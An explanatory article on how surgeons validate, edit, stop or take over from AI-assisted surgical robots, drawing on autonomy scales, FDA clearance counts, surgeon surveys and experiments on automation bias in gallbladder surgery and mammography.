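# Human override and validation of AI recommendations in surgical robotics

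## What surgical robots recommend and how surgeons can intervene

A surgical robot is a motorised machine that holds, guides or moves instruments during an operation. Most surgical robots copy the surgeon's hand movements. On the best-known model, the da Vinci from the American company Intuitive, the surgeon sits at a console, watches a camera image of the inside of the body and moves two hand controls. The instruments repeat each movement, often at a reduced scale. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that even the newest da Vinci leaves both the camera and the instruments under the surgeon's control.

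Surgical software now outlines organs on a video image, suggests where to place an implant or locates the tip of an instrument, and experimental robots carry out whole steps of an operation themselves. Much of this software is learned, meaning it derives its rules from examples such as scans or recorded operations. An AI recommendation is a judgement or action that learned software proposes to the surgical team. Validation is the surgeon's check of one recommendation, for one patient, before acting on it. Override is any act by which the surgeon changes, rejects or stops what the machine proposes or does.

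### Where learned software enters

Engineers commonly split a robot's work into sensing, planning and acting. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the safeguards in both fields along these lines. It also notes that humans remain legally and ethically responsible, however much the machine contributes.

Sensing means establishing where things are. A robot that works from a scan depends on registration, the alignment of that scan or plan with the patient's body, and an error in registration affects every later step. Learned software can help when the anatomy has moved since the scan. In a lung biopsy, for example, the suspicious nodule may no longer lie where the CT scan showed it. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale AI software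 that addresses this problem on Intuitive's Ion biopsy robot. The software compares live images with the original plan and adjusts the view along the route to the nodule. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) describes a similar tool, without a robot arm, for keyhole joint surgery. It builds a 3D model of the patient's anatomy from an MRI or CT scan and lays it over the live video.

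Planning software proposes details of the operation, such as the path of a screw or the angle of a bone cut. In today's robots for bone and brain surgery, the surgeon usually has to turn the AI's suggestion into robot commands. This step is a safeguard, but it also limits smooth integration, as Cho and colleagues note. Makers who want faster workflows therefore have a reason to remove it.

Learned software has progressed least in acting. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. About 70 per cent of the studies dealt with moving the camera, and most of the rest with handling tissue or helping with stitches. Of the evaluations, 62 per cent used phantoms (artificial models of anatomy), and the rest used computer simulation and ex vivo tissue (tissue outside a living body) in equal shares.

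Commercial robots for knee replacement restrict the path of the saw and follow cuts that someone planned beforehand. In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recordings of 21 knee operations to generate the cutting movements itself from the scans, the video and the tracked positions of the bones. Over seven bench trials on an artificial knee, it reached an average success rate of 86 per cent across the six standard cuts. That is respectable for a prototype but far too low for use on patients, because surgeons cannot put back bone that has been cut away.

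### From approving a plan to taking over

The surgeon can approve a suggestion, edit it, reject it, limit the robot's movement in advance, stop the robot or take over from it. The time available for these actions shrinks in that order, from days to fractions of a second. What the surgeon needs to know also changes, but less steadily.

Surgeons approve some recommendations before the operation and others during it. The TSolution One, a Think Surgical robot that mills bone for knee and hip implants, comes with software that plans the procedure around the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon reviews the plan before milling starts. Approval looks like the easiest way to intervene because the surgeon can do this review at a desk, but a useful review requires the scans, the reasons for operating and an independent idea of what a good plan would look like. Without that idea, the surgeon can only sign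 off on the plan, not judge it. Approval during the operation is quicker, perhaps taking seconds when the suggestion is a line on a video screen, although the surgeon can usually wait because nothing moves until they act.

Editing a plan requires more knowledge than approving it, because changing one part can affect others. Tilting a knee implant to correct one gap between the bones, for example, can open another. Editing takes as long as approval plus the time the software needs to recalculate. The Mona Lisa, a prostate biopsy robot, proposes a set of needle targets that the surgeon can customise. Surgeons can also edit some plans during the operation. Cho and colleagues describe an experimental system for placing screws in the spine that displays the planned path over the surgeon's view and lets the surgeon change it.

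To reject a suggestion, the surgeon needs a reason to doubt it and another way to proceed. Reasons for doubt are often hard to find because a learned model gives an answer without the reasoning behind it. Researchers have proposed remedies such as maps of the image regions that influenced the output and warnings when the model is uncertain, but these have mostly not been implemented in surgical robots. Surgeons can reject a suggestion with little consequence before the robot moves, but after the first cut it may be too late.

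Limits on movement work differently, because the surgeon sets them in advance and they take effect later without anyone's attention. The usual limit is a virtual boundary around a zone in the software's map that the tool cannot enter, whether the robot or the surgeon is pushing it. The surgeon must know where the danger is and whether the registration is accurate. If the registration is three millimetres off, the boundary around a nerve will also be three millimetres off and will keep the tool out of the wrong area. Limits can also control the order of steps. The ArthroCut software, for instance, blocks any cutting command that does not follow a valid alignment of the saw.

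Stopping the robot requires less knowledge than any other intervention, because the surgeon only has to see that something is wrong, not know what it is or what to do next. The difficulty is reacting in time. If a cutter advances at five millimetres a second and a nerve lies three millimetres ahead, the surgeon has 0.6 seconds to notice the problem, decide to stop and press the control, and noticing will take most of that time. Stopping must also be safe. A bone cutter does no further damage once halted, but a half-sealed vessel keeps bleeding if the robot stops.

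Takeover, in which the surgeon resumes manual control of a task the robot was performing, allows the least time and requires the most knowledge of the situation. The surgeon must understand what the robot has finished, what it is holding, what remains and why it failed, and must still have the manual skill to continue. Cho and colleagues say that a supervising surgeon needs continuous awareness of the situation, a quick way to judge how well the system is performing, and controls that respond fast without disrupting the work. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of human factors in robotic surgery, recommends that every automated function have a declared handover plan, known failure modes, override rights and a specified type of supervisor who is accountable for it. These design recommendations do not establish how quickly a surgeon who has been watching for twenty minutes can take over a half-finished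 stitch.

### Levels of autonomy

How many of these controls matter in an operation depends on how much the robot does alone. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, modelled on the one engineers use for self-driving cars. The important step for override is from level 1, where the surgeon controls the tool continuously, to level 2, where control is discrete. At level 2, for example, the surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, then watches the robot sew and intervenes if necessary. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) describes dental implant robots at both levels. With a level 1 robot, the dentist holds the drill while the robot steadies it and keeps it on course, whereas a level 2 robot drills the hole itself while the dentist watches.

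Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) are the main source on how real machines are distributed over the scale. For *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, they screened 37,981 records in FDA databases and found 49 surgical robots with clearances between 2015 and 2023. Their version of the scale starts at level 1, so it includes at that level the robots that only copy the surgeon's hand movements, which Yang and colleagues would put at level 0.

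| Level | What the robot does | Surgical example | Robots in the count by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's hand | The da Vinci | Included in level 1 |
| 1: robot assistance | Guides or steadies the tool under the surgeon's continuous control | A dental robot that keeps the hand-held drill on its planned path | 42 (86%) |
| 2: task autonomy | Performs a specific task that the surgeon starts | The AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet after the surgeon completes a treatment map | 4 (8%) |
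| 3: conditional autonomy | Generates a plan, which the surgeon selects or approves, and carries it out | The TSolution One | 3 (6%) |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A hypothetical "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon | 0 |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs an entire operation without a human | None exists | 0 |

The levels in the table are less firm than they look, and a number means little unless the reader knows whose scale it comes from. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, assign level 4 to robotic bone milling, while Lee and colleagues assign level 3 to the TSolution One, which does the same kind of work. The 2017 definition also allows a level 3 robot to work without close oversight, but the surgeon using a TSolution One is supposed to watch the monitor and the cutting tool throughout.

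An older technical report on medical equipment from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, avoids some of this trouble by making clear which jobs the human still has. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022) explains that the report separates four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. On the TSolution One, the software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors the result.

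A highly autonomous robot does not necessarily use machine learning. Makers reported machine-learning features to the FDA for only two of the 49 robots, and those features helped with registration, camera control and measurement. The makers of three others advertised such features on their websites, although the FDA's summaries did not mention them. Neither source listed any for the TSolution One, one of the most autonomous robots, whose milling follows a program. Experience with programmed robots is therefore limited evidence of how surgeons will cope with software whose errors are harder to predict, though the difference may matter little to a surgeon standing by to stop the robot.

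The count stops in December 2023, and nobody appears to have published a newer one. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still relies on the 2023 count and reports no level 4 or 5 device in clinical use. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* that the FDA has now authorised more than 50 robotic systems, but that total is not broken down by level.

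Regulators have so far relied on the surgeon's control of the robot. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", reasoning that the surgeon directly and continuously controls every cleared system. Lee and colleagues think automated planning and milling already fit this description poorly. They observe that level 2 and 3 robots limit risk by having the surgeon review and choose what the robot will do, but doubt this will be enough for more autonomous machines. In September 2026 the FDA issued a 50-page draft on what manufacturers should submit before selling surgical robots, which Kelly (2026) summarises in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*. The draft covers topics such as control of instrument motion, software, labelling and training. The agency discussed autonomous capabilities at a separate public workshop on 2 and 3 December.

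### Acceptance, trust and reliance

Many surveys of whether surgeons want such tools draw on the technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989. In this model, a person's intention to use a tool depends on its perceived usefulness, which is how much they believe it would improve their work, and its perceived ease of use, which is how far they believe it would be free of effort. Intention in turn predicts use. Tools that seem easier to use also tend to seem more useful. Researchers measure these beliefs with questionnaires, typically by asking people how strongly they agree with statements. Later versions of the model add trust, which matters more when users cannot inspect how a system reaches its answers. The model predicts willingness to use a tool, or clinical acceptance, better than it predicts behaviour in an operating theatre, and surgeons'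 actual use of AI tools can lag well behind their stated interest. It also does not address whether using the tool is a good idea on a given occasion.

That last matter depends on the difference between trust and reliance. Trust is the surgeon's expectation that the machine will help when the outcome is uncertain, and reliance is the behaviour of following its recommendations. The two often occur together, but a surgeon who distrusts a program may follow it anyway when short of time, and one who trusts it may still check because the patient's anatomy is unusual. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires a record of what surgeons do with particular recommendations, including wrong ones.

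| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon accepts it | The patient gets the benefit of good advice | The machine's error reaches the patient |
| The surgeon rejects it | Good advice goes to waste | The surgeon catches the error |

Appropriate reliance means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A single accuracy score may not show whether a surgeon does this. Suppose the software is right in 95 cases out of 100. A surgeon who accepts every recommendation decides correctly 95 times but catches none of the five errors. A colleague who rejects the five wrong recommendations and five good ones also decides correctly 95 times. Rejecting the good ones probably causes a delay or a slightly worse implant position, whereas any of the five errors the first surgeon accepted might be a cut in the wrong place.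 Real decisions are harder to score because experienced surgeons can disagree about where the right cut lies.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, a surgeon might cut along a projected line although the tissue beneath it looks wrong, or overlook a slipped registration because no alarm sounded. Accepting bad advice shows automation bias only if something in the scans or on the screen could have revealed the error. Otherwise, a more sceptical surgeon would have done no better, and training surgeons to be vigilant would not help.

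## What surgeons say they want from AI assistance

Surgeons seem to want AI that shows them the anatomy more than AI that advises them what to do. For *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (2026), Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues surveyed 53 surgeons from 19 countries. They first recruited people attending a course in Utrecht on keyhole surgery of the stomach and oesophagus, who passed the questionnaire on to colleagues. The questionnaire's images came from robotic operations to remove the oesophagus, but only 12 of the 53 surgeons usually operate with a robot, and another 36 usually do keyhole surgery without one. The researchers acknowledge that people who sign up for such a course may also be keener on new technology than most surgeons.

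For each of five kinds of assistance, the surgeons saw two still images, the plain camera view and the same view with an AI overlay. They then rated how useful that assistance would be as part of a larger system, from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful).

| Kind of assistance | What the software does | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy recognition | Identifies structures in the image | 4.57 | 0.54 |
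| Risk detection | Points out structures the surgeon might injure | 4.45 | 0.72 |
| Vision–language model | Responds in words to what the image shows | 3.94 | 0.97 |
| Decision guidance | Advises on what to do | 3.51 | 1.15 |
| Step recognition | Names the current stage of the operation | 3.36 | 1.11 |

The differences between the top two scores and between the bottom two could easily be due to chance, but the gaps between each pair and the vision–language model in the middle are statistically significant. Even so, 3.51 is above the midpoint of the scale, so these surgeons were lukewarm about advice, not hostile to it. Their answers also varied more for decision guidance, with a standard deviation about twice that for anatomy recognition, although scores near the top of a scale have less room to spread.

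Badaloni and colleagues did not test why the surgeons preferred some functions to others. One plausible reason is that a surgeon can check an outline by eye. If the software colours a strip of tissue and labels it a nerve, the surgeon can look at the tissue and ignore the label if it is wrong. Advice to stop dissecting or switch to open surgery is harder to check because it also depends on the patient's condition and the risks of the alternatives, little of which is visible on the screen. To check it, the surgeon would have to redo the reasoning, so the advice would save little work.

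The scores only partly fit this explanation. Step recognition scored lowest, even though it should be the easiest output to check, since surgeons normally know which step they are on. Presumably it scored badly because it tells them what they already know. Surgeons may most welcome information that is both new to them and easy to check, but new information tends to be harder to check. An outline of a nerve hidden under fat is more useful than an outline of one in plain view, but the surgeon cannot confirm it by eye.

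Other explanations are possible. Surgeons may regard decisions as the core of their job and resent help with them. Still images may also have made decision guidance seem less useful than it is, because such guidance depends on what happened earlier in the operation. Finally, 30 of the 53 respondents ranked safety first among three possible aims for AI, which would favour any function that warns of an injury.

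Surveys with broader questions had similar results. Kinross, Lam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 122 bowel surgeons, mostly British consultants, for *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*. They expected AI to help patients most through documentation and imaging, and less through decision support during surgery. They also trusted it more with administrative tasks than with clinical decisions. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Orthopedic Practice* (Baciu, Măciuceanu Zărnescu and colleagues, 2026), 30 per cent of 166 Romanian orthopaedic doctors expected the greatest benefit in diagnosis, 21 per cent in planning before surgery and 11 per cent in the operation itself. Robotic surgery may be a partial exception. In *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level* (Chen, Wang, Sarin and colleagues, 2025), 20 of 55 surgeons chose AI-assisted navigation or guidance as the new robotic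 function they most wanted, though it is unclear whether they wanted AI to show them the anatomy or to recommend what to do.

### Confidence without experience

In the survey by Badaloni and colleagues, 75.5 per cent of the surgeons said they were confident about relying on clinically validated AI tools during surgery, yet 79.2 per cent had never used an AI tool in an operation. At least 29 of the 53 were therefore confident about relying on tools they had never used in surgery. The question's wording helps to explain this, because "clinically validated" meant that a tool had passed clinical studies or been approved for clinical use, so the surgeons were asked about tools that others had already tested. Those who agreed may have been trusting regulators and researchers as much as the software. Their answers are weak evidence of how closely they would check a particular outline in a particular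 patient.

Badaloni and colleagues suspect that few surgeons use these tools because few have access to them. Their figures are consistent with this, since 80 per cent of the most experienced surgeons and 82 per cent of the least experienced had never used one. *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum*, a September 2026 review, also fits this explanation, as it found that most evidence on AI during surgery still comes from old recordings or early demonstrations.

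Surgeons also report obstacles that have little to do with overruling the software. The British bowel surgeons saw barriers in a lack of regulatory guidance (86 per cent), cost (79 per cent) and distrust among surgeons (72 per cent). In *Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery*, a 2026 survey in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, the most common complaint was that AI tools did not fit into existing hospital systems.

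The surgeons in the Badaloni survey also said which career stages need the help. They could choose more than one, and 91 per cent chose surgeons in advanced training, 85 per cent residents and 70 per cent consultants. This is understandable, since juniors have the most to learn about the anatomy. But juniors are also likely to be worse at noticing when an outline is wrong, so those who stand to gain most from the software may be the least able to validate its output.

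### What interviews add

In January 2026 Thornton and colleagues published an interview study in *JAMA Surgery* on what happens to expectations once a hospital has bought an AI system. *Gaps Between Surgeon Expectations and Real-World Effects of Intraoperative Artificial Intelligence* (Maikhuri, 2026) summarises the study. Thornton's team interviewed 30 surgeons and 17 people who had led the introduction of the Operating Room Black Box at three large academic centres. This system records sound and video in the operating theatre, flags cases for review and rates how well the team follows the safety checklist.

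Of the surgeons, 57 per cent were neutral about the system, 37 per cent were favourable and 7 per cent were negative. In interviews, surgeons were disappointed that the AI needed a lot of extra training before anyone could use it, that data on individual cases were slow and difficult to obtain, that the system had little ability to predict complications, and that it led to few academic publications or other research output. None of these complaints was about override, which is unsurprising because the system mainly reviews operations instead of directing them. The interviews do show that surgeons can lose interest in a tool long before override becomes an issue. In ConsultantLive's *Bringing AI to the OR*, Courtney Balentine, who worked on the study, expected early gains in areas such as checklists, specimen handling and education.

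Some early users of the da Vinci 5, the newest version of the robot, also want help after the operation. In *Qualitative perspectives of early surgeon users* (2026), a gynaecological surgeon wanted AI to grade each part of a procedure and list what to improve, and a chest surgeon wanted it to choose and join video clips. This kind of feedback causes little difficulty because the operation is over and a surgeon has plenty of time to disagree with a grade.

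Clinicians outside surgery speak more directly about control. A nurse practitioner interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of acute care, said that "you should be able to override the tool's recommendation". A nurse in the same study trusted AI "50%" and still worked through the reasoning herself. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues interviewed 11 heart specialists about software that estimates whether a patient can be spared further tests. Eight valued it as a way to clarify or verify their own analysis. One of the open questions the researchers list is what to do when a doctor's assessment differs from the software's.

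These clinicians describe AI as a second opinion and want to make the final decision themselves. Their statements are good evidence of what they think a tool should offer, but they might insist on an override and still leave the tool switched off.

### What models of acceptance can show

Several research groups have tried to identify which beliefs are associated with doctors' willingness to use AI. They start from the technology acceptance model or a related model, use questionnaire answers to score each belief, and estimate how strongly the scores are associated.

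Among the Romanian orthopaedic doctors, perceived usefulness had the strongest link with a favourable attitude to AI (β = 0.27), followed by digital skills (0.22), perceived advantages over current methods (0.21), and ease of use and trust (0.18 each). Attitude was in turn strongly linked to intention to use AI (0.65). Baciu and colleagues measured attitude and intention with only one question each, and they warn that collecting all the answers from the same people at the same time may have inflated the links. They also point out that greater acceptance does not necessarily make care safer, because doctors who trust AI highly may overlook its errors.

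In *How physicians embrace AI* (2026), Cicin and Gürkan surveyed 414 physicians in Türkiye between June and September 2023 and found that ease of use had the largest standardised coefficient (β) for trust, at 0.277. If two physicians give the same answers about AI's usefulness, their colleagues' opinions and the other beliefs in the model, but one scores a standard deviation higher on ease of use, the model predicts that this physician will score 0.277 of a standard deviation higher on trust. This does not mean that ease of use accounts for 27.7 per cent of trust.

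The survey also does not show that making a tool easier to use would make physicians trust it more. The researchers assumed in advance that ease of use affects trust, and a survey taken at a single time cannot confirm that direction. Physicians who already trust AI may expect it to be easy to use, and general enthusiasm for AI could raise both scores. It is also uncertain whether ease of use is the strongest predictor, because its margin of error (0.172 to 0.383) overlaps heavily with that for the views of colleagues and other important people (0.135 to 0.345, with a coefficient of 0.237).

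Ease of use had an even weaker link with intention to use AI. It had no clear direct link with intention, and the indirect path through trust was about 0.04 (0.277 from ease to trust, multiplied by 0.141 from trust to intention). The survey did not define AI, and 71 per cent of the physicians worked in institutions that did not use it, so many were rating the ease of something they had perhaps never used at work. In a surgical robot, ease of use could also weaken validation. Surgeons might find a screen that lets them accept a plan with one tap very easy to use, and check the plan less carefully as a result.

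In this study, "perceived behavioural control" means feeling able to use AI, for example because one has the knowledge and the equipment. It does not mean the power to override the machine, as the name might suggest, so the study contains no evidence about override.

For the largest of these surveys, *Artificial intelligence in trauma and emergency surgery* (2026), Dal Mas, Massaro and colleagues collected answers from 650 physicians in 72 countries between November 2021 and August 2022. They analysed 624 of these responses after dropping continents with few respondents. Expected performance, which is close to perceived usefulness, had by far the largest coefficient for intention to adopt AI (0.607). Part of this association may come from overlap between the survey questions. One statement measuring expected performance was that AI supports complex clinical decisions, and one measuring intention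 was that AI facilitates clinical decision making. Someone who agrees with the first is almost certain to agree with the second, and neither mentions a plan to use AI.

Dal Mas and colleagues also asked whether surgeons should share responsibility with the makers of AI tools, the people who manage the data and those who maintain the systems. Agreement was associated with a stronger intention to adopt AI (0.287). The paper presents this as a direct effect, but its other figures suggest that it is the total effect. The path through expected performance accounts for 0.168 and three smaller paths add about 0.04, leaving about 0.08 for the direct effect. If 0.287 is the total, surgeons who favour shared responsibility are keener on AI mostly because they also expect better performance from it.

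Dal Mas and colleagues state that surgeons find AI more useful when they can validate, override or adjust its recommendations. They take this claim from earlier literature and did not ask about it in their own survey. Whether a manufacturer should share the blame for a bad outcome is a separate question from whether a surgeon can move a cutting line. It is plausible that surgeons are more willing to accept AI they can override, and the interviews make this more plausible, but testing it requires an experiment.

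### Does the power to adjust raise acceptance?

The best-known experiments on this question come from business research and involve no surgeons. They study algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than people's. However, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. In earlier work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, most participants also chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its record, and many rejected it only after seeing it make mistakes.

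Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, then tried giving people some control. In the first of three studies, 288 participants predicted how 20 real school pupils had ranked on a standardised mathematics test, using nine facts about each pupil. They could earn up to five dollars for accuracy. A statistical model could make the predictions for them, and the participants knew that it was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. The researchers assigned them to four groups:

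- The "can't change" group chose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own.
- The "adjust by 10" group had the same choice but could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentile points.
- The "change 10" group could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with any figure they liked.
- The "use freely" group saw every forecast by the model and could follow it as much or as little as they wished.

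People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and this made their predictions more accurate. The second study varied how much they could adjust the forecasts, which made surprisingly little difference. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily greater control. In the third study, participants who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model forecast better than they did, and more willing to use a model again.

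The effect may not be specific to machines. In a supplementary experiment, participants also preferred forecasts from a non-expert person when they could modify them. People may dislike committing in advance to any adviser they expect to be wrong sometimes.

These results suggest that even a modest override, such as letting the surgeon shift a planned cut by a few millimetres, could make surgeons more willing to use a robot's plan. But the participants did not need an effective override to feel better about the model. A control too limited to prevent a serious error might reassure surgeons almost as much as one that works, so a manufacturer could gain acceptance without making the robot safer.

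The experiment also differs from surgery. Its model forecast well, and people often make such forecasts worse by adjusting them, so a tight limit on adjustments kept participants from doing much damage. In an operation, the most important error may be a large one, such as a plan aligned to the wrong part of a bone, and a limit of a few millimetres would stop the surgeon from correcting it. The stakes are also higher in surgery, since a student who misjudges a test score loses part of a five-dollar bonus, while a surgeon may injure a patient and have to answer for it. That could make control more important to surgeons than to students, or make surgeons reluctant to use a fallible tool however much control they have.

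More control does not reliably make people more accepting of an algorithm, even in a simple forecasting task. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) later repeated the test of control over the output with online participants and only partly confirmed the earlier result. They also let some people shape the model itself. Choosing the algorithm that learned from the data reduced aversion, but choosing which facts it used did not, and controlling both the model and its output worked no better than controlling either alone.

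No published study appears to have varied surgeons' power to override an AI recommendation and then measured their trust in the tool or their use of it. The nearest evidence comes from other areas of health care. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, describes a study of AI-assisted nursing care plans in which people trusted the AI more when told that humans kept control of the decisions. The experiment varied what participants were told about human control, but they did not exercise any control themselves.

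*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) comes closer to clinical behaviour. In the study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians worked through 21 written cases, and the researchers recorded both their trust and whether they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. They did not compare clinicians who could reject the advice with others who could not. A surgical version could show three groups of surgeons the same implant plans and let one group only accept or decline them, another edit them within limits and the third edit them freely. If some of the plans contained errors, the experiment would also show whether the freedom to edit helped surgeons correct the errors or only made the surgeons more comfortable.

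Freedom to reject advice can also reduce accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) tested doctors looking for disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous. The AI's guidance improved their decisions overall, but they disregarded its correct advice in nearly 16 per cent of cases. In 9 per cent of the decisions they changed, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI was correct. Experienced examiners were more prone to this than novices, and were more confident whether or not the AI was right.

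## An experiment with wrong AI cutting lines in gallbladder surgery

Being able to reject a bad suggestion protects the patient only if the surgeon notices that it is bad. Morais, Godbole, Filicori and colleagues tested this in 2026 on robotic gallbladder removal. The most feared mistake in this operation is cutting the main bile duct after mistaking it for the small duct that leads to the gallbladder. The researchers showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from such operations, with overlays suggesting where to cut. The overlays imitated the output of an AI system, and some of them were wrong.

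*The surgeon in the loop* (STITCHES, 2026), a newsletter summary of this controlled two-phase experiment, reports that the surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong overlays (60.6 per cent) and 76.9 per cent of the correct ones. Overall, 65.4 per cent of their decisions were right.

The only whole numbers that fit these percentages are 160 correct overlays, of which the surgeons accepted 123. That makes 231 decisions in total. If every surgeon had judged an overlay on every frame, there would have been 380 decisions, so either each surgeon judged overlays on only some of the frames or some answers are missing from the analysis.

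| | Correct overlay | Wrong overlay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon accepted it | 123 | 43 | 166 |
| Surgeon rejected it | 37 | 28 | 65 |
| Total | 160 | 71 | 231 |

The surgeons could tell good lines from bad ones, but not well. Overall, 69 per cent of the lines were correct, compared with 74 per cent of those the surgeons accepted, so a surgeon's approval was only slight evidence that a line was safe. More than half of the lines they rejected were correct.

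The sample is small. If the 71 decisions on wrong overlays were independent, the margin of error around 60.6 per cent would run from about 49 to 72 per cent. The real margin is probably wider, because a surgeon who accepts one wrong overlay is likely to accept others.

### Accuracy and harm

Three quantities determine how often a surgeon decides correctly. Let q be the share of suggestions that are correct, a the share of correct suggestions that the surgeon accepts, and r the share of wrong suggestions that the surgeon rejects. Then:

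accuracy = qa + (1 − q)r

In this experiment q was 0.693, a was 0.769 and r was 0.394, so accuracy was 0.693 × 0.769 + 0.307 × 0.394, or about 0.654. A surgeon who accepted every overlay without looking would have had an a of 1 and an r of 0, giving an accuracy of 0.693. The surgeons' judgement therefore lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

Checking could still be worthwhile, because accuracy counts a needless rejection and a wrong cut as equally bad. Compared with accepting every line, checking caught 28 wrong lines and rejected 37 good ones. It was worthwhile if following a wrong line does more than 37/28, or about 1.3, times as much harm as rejecting a good one. A patient with a cut bile duct may need major repair surgery, so checking easily meets this condition, provided that surgeons who reject a line then choose a safe one themselves.

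In general, checking beats accepting everything when a wrong cut is more than q(1 − a) / ((1 − q)r) times as bad as a needless rejection. If the software were right 95 per cent of the time and the surgeons behaved as they did here, this threshold would rise to about 11, because there would be fewer errors to catch and more good lines to discard. Surgeons would presumably reject fewer good lines from better software, which would lower the threshold, but they might also catch a smaller share of its errors, which would raise it.

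Some surgeons may have accepted a wrong line because they would have cut there anyway, not because of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) used a stricter measure in an experiment where 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI support. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned judgements they had got right alone at a rate of 7 per cent. This rate excludes people who would have been wrong anyway, so it is not comparable with the 60.6 per cent for gallbladder surgery.

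### What experience changed in mammography

The gallbladder figures pool all 19 surgeons, but an earlier experiment in radiology separated its participants by experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong, nearly the same share as in the gallbladder experiment.

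| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong | Overall accuracy, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column applies the formula above with 70 per cent of the suggestions correct. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent, and only the very experienced radiologists did slightly better. The radiologists had a harder task than the surgeons, because after rejecting a wrong grade they still had to pick the right one from several others.

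When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct grades as the inexperienced ones, but most of their grades were still wrong. This supports the worry that junior surgeons are the least able to validate AI output. But in the study of Barrett's oesophagus, experienced examiners were more likely than novices to abandon a right answer that the AI had supported. Senior surgeons may therefore reject more of the AI's cutting lines, including good ones as well as bad.

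The problem also arises with human advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice worsened physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether it came from an AI system or a human expert.

The gallbladder and BI-RADS experiments both tested visible advice, but software can also mislead by leaving something out. In a 2026 study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also spent less time looking at these cancers. The surgical equivalent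 would be an overlay that marks several structures to avoid but omits the bile duct.

### From still frames to a live operation

Wrong lines are probably harder to reject on a still frame than during an operation, when the surgeon can move the camera, pull on the tissue and remember what lay under it a minute ago. Each of these can reveal a bad suggestion, so in this respect the experiment may overstate how many wrong lines surgeons would accept in a real operation.

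An operation also brings distractions and time pressure, which have the opposite effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* argues that time pressure amplifies automation bias in surgery. Aubreville's results only partly support this. Pathologists under time pressure were not misled by wrong advice more often, but relying on the AI appeared to hurt their performance more.

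The software itself may also do worse on live images. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, using an AI tool. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on who held the probe. How a surgeon handles the camera could affect an overlay in the same way, causing errors that would not appear in a set of selected frames.

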